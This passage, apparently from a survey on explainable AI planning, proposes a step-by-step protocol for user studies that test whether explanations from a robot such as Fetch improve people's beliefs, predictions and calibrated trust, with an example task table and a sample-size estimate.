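It also matters when participants are asked about their trust. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained why, but it recovered better over time when the robot gave an explanation. A single questionnaire right after the refusal would have missed this benefit.

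### A protocol for testing explanations

A study can avoid most of these problems without special equipment. The following procedure combines the best features of the studies above with some additions.

1. **Measure beliefs first.** Ask what people think is true of the task, in neutral wording that doesn't give the answers away. Include facts on which they probably agree with the agent. Moorman and colleagues propose questioning people about each fact and counting how many facts would have to change to match the truth. Since the questions may themselves draw attention to the facts, leave them out for some participants.

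2. **Show the plan and record the reaction.** Ask people whether the plan is the best one, how surprised they are, and whether they want an explanation.

3. **Assign explanations at random.** Do this whether or not people asked for one. Include a group with no explanation and a group with an empty one. The other groups could get an MCE, an MPE and a rival method's answer.

4. **Ask people to judge the plan again.** Over the whole study, use good plans, inefficient plans and plans that fail, so that people can't do well just by trusting the agent. In some cases, the agent's own model should be wrong in a way that people have a chance to notice.

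5. **Measure beliefs again.** Count the false beliefs that people have corrected and any new ones they have formed. The count can't replace the judgement of the plan. A Fetch user who learns only that moving requires a tucked hand is exactly as close to Fetch's model as one who learns only that it requires a crouch, but the plan makes sense only to the first.

6. **Test people on new tasks without explanations.** Choose tasks that show what they have learned, and repeat some of them a few days later.

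7. **Measure trust separately and more than once.** Ask whether people would let the agent carry out each plan. A good explanation should make them more willing to accept good plans and less willing to accept bad ones.

8. **Analyse everyone.** Include people who passed, didn't want an explanation or ran out of time, since some of them may have found the explanation confusing.

Step 6 could use three short tasks for Fetch. The table shows whether someone who reasons correctly from what they know would predict Fetch's behaviour.

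| New task | What Fetch does | No explanation | MCE | MPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive away with its arm out and torso up | Tucks, then drives | wrong | right | right |
| Drive away with its arm tucked and torso up | Lowers its torso, then drives | wrong | wrong | right |
| Pick up a block and stay where it is | Picks up the block | right | right | right |

The second task shows the price of a short explanation. The third catches people who have merely concluded that Fetch always tucks its arm.

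Such a study needs far more people than the map studies had. If an explanation raises the share of correct judgements from 60% to 75%, and each person judges one plan, researchers need about 150 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. They need fewer if each person judges several plans, but 12 answers from one person are less informative than one answer each from 12 people.
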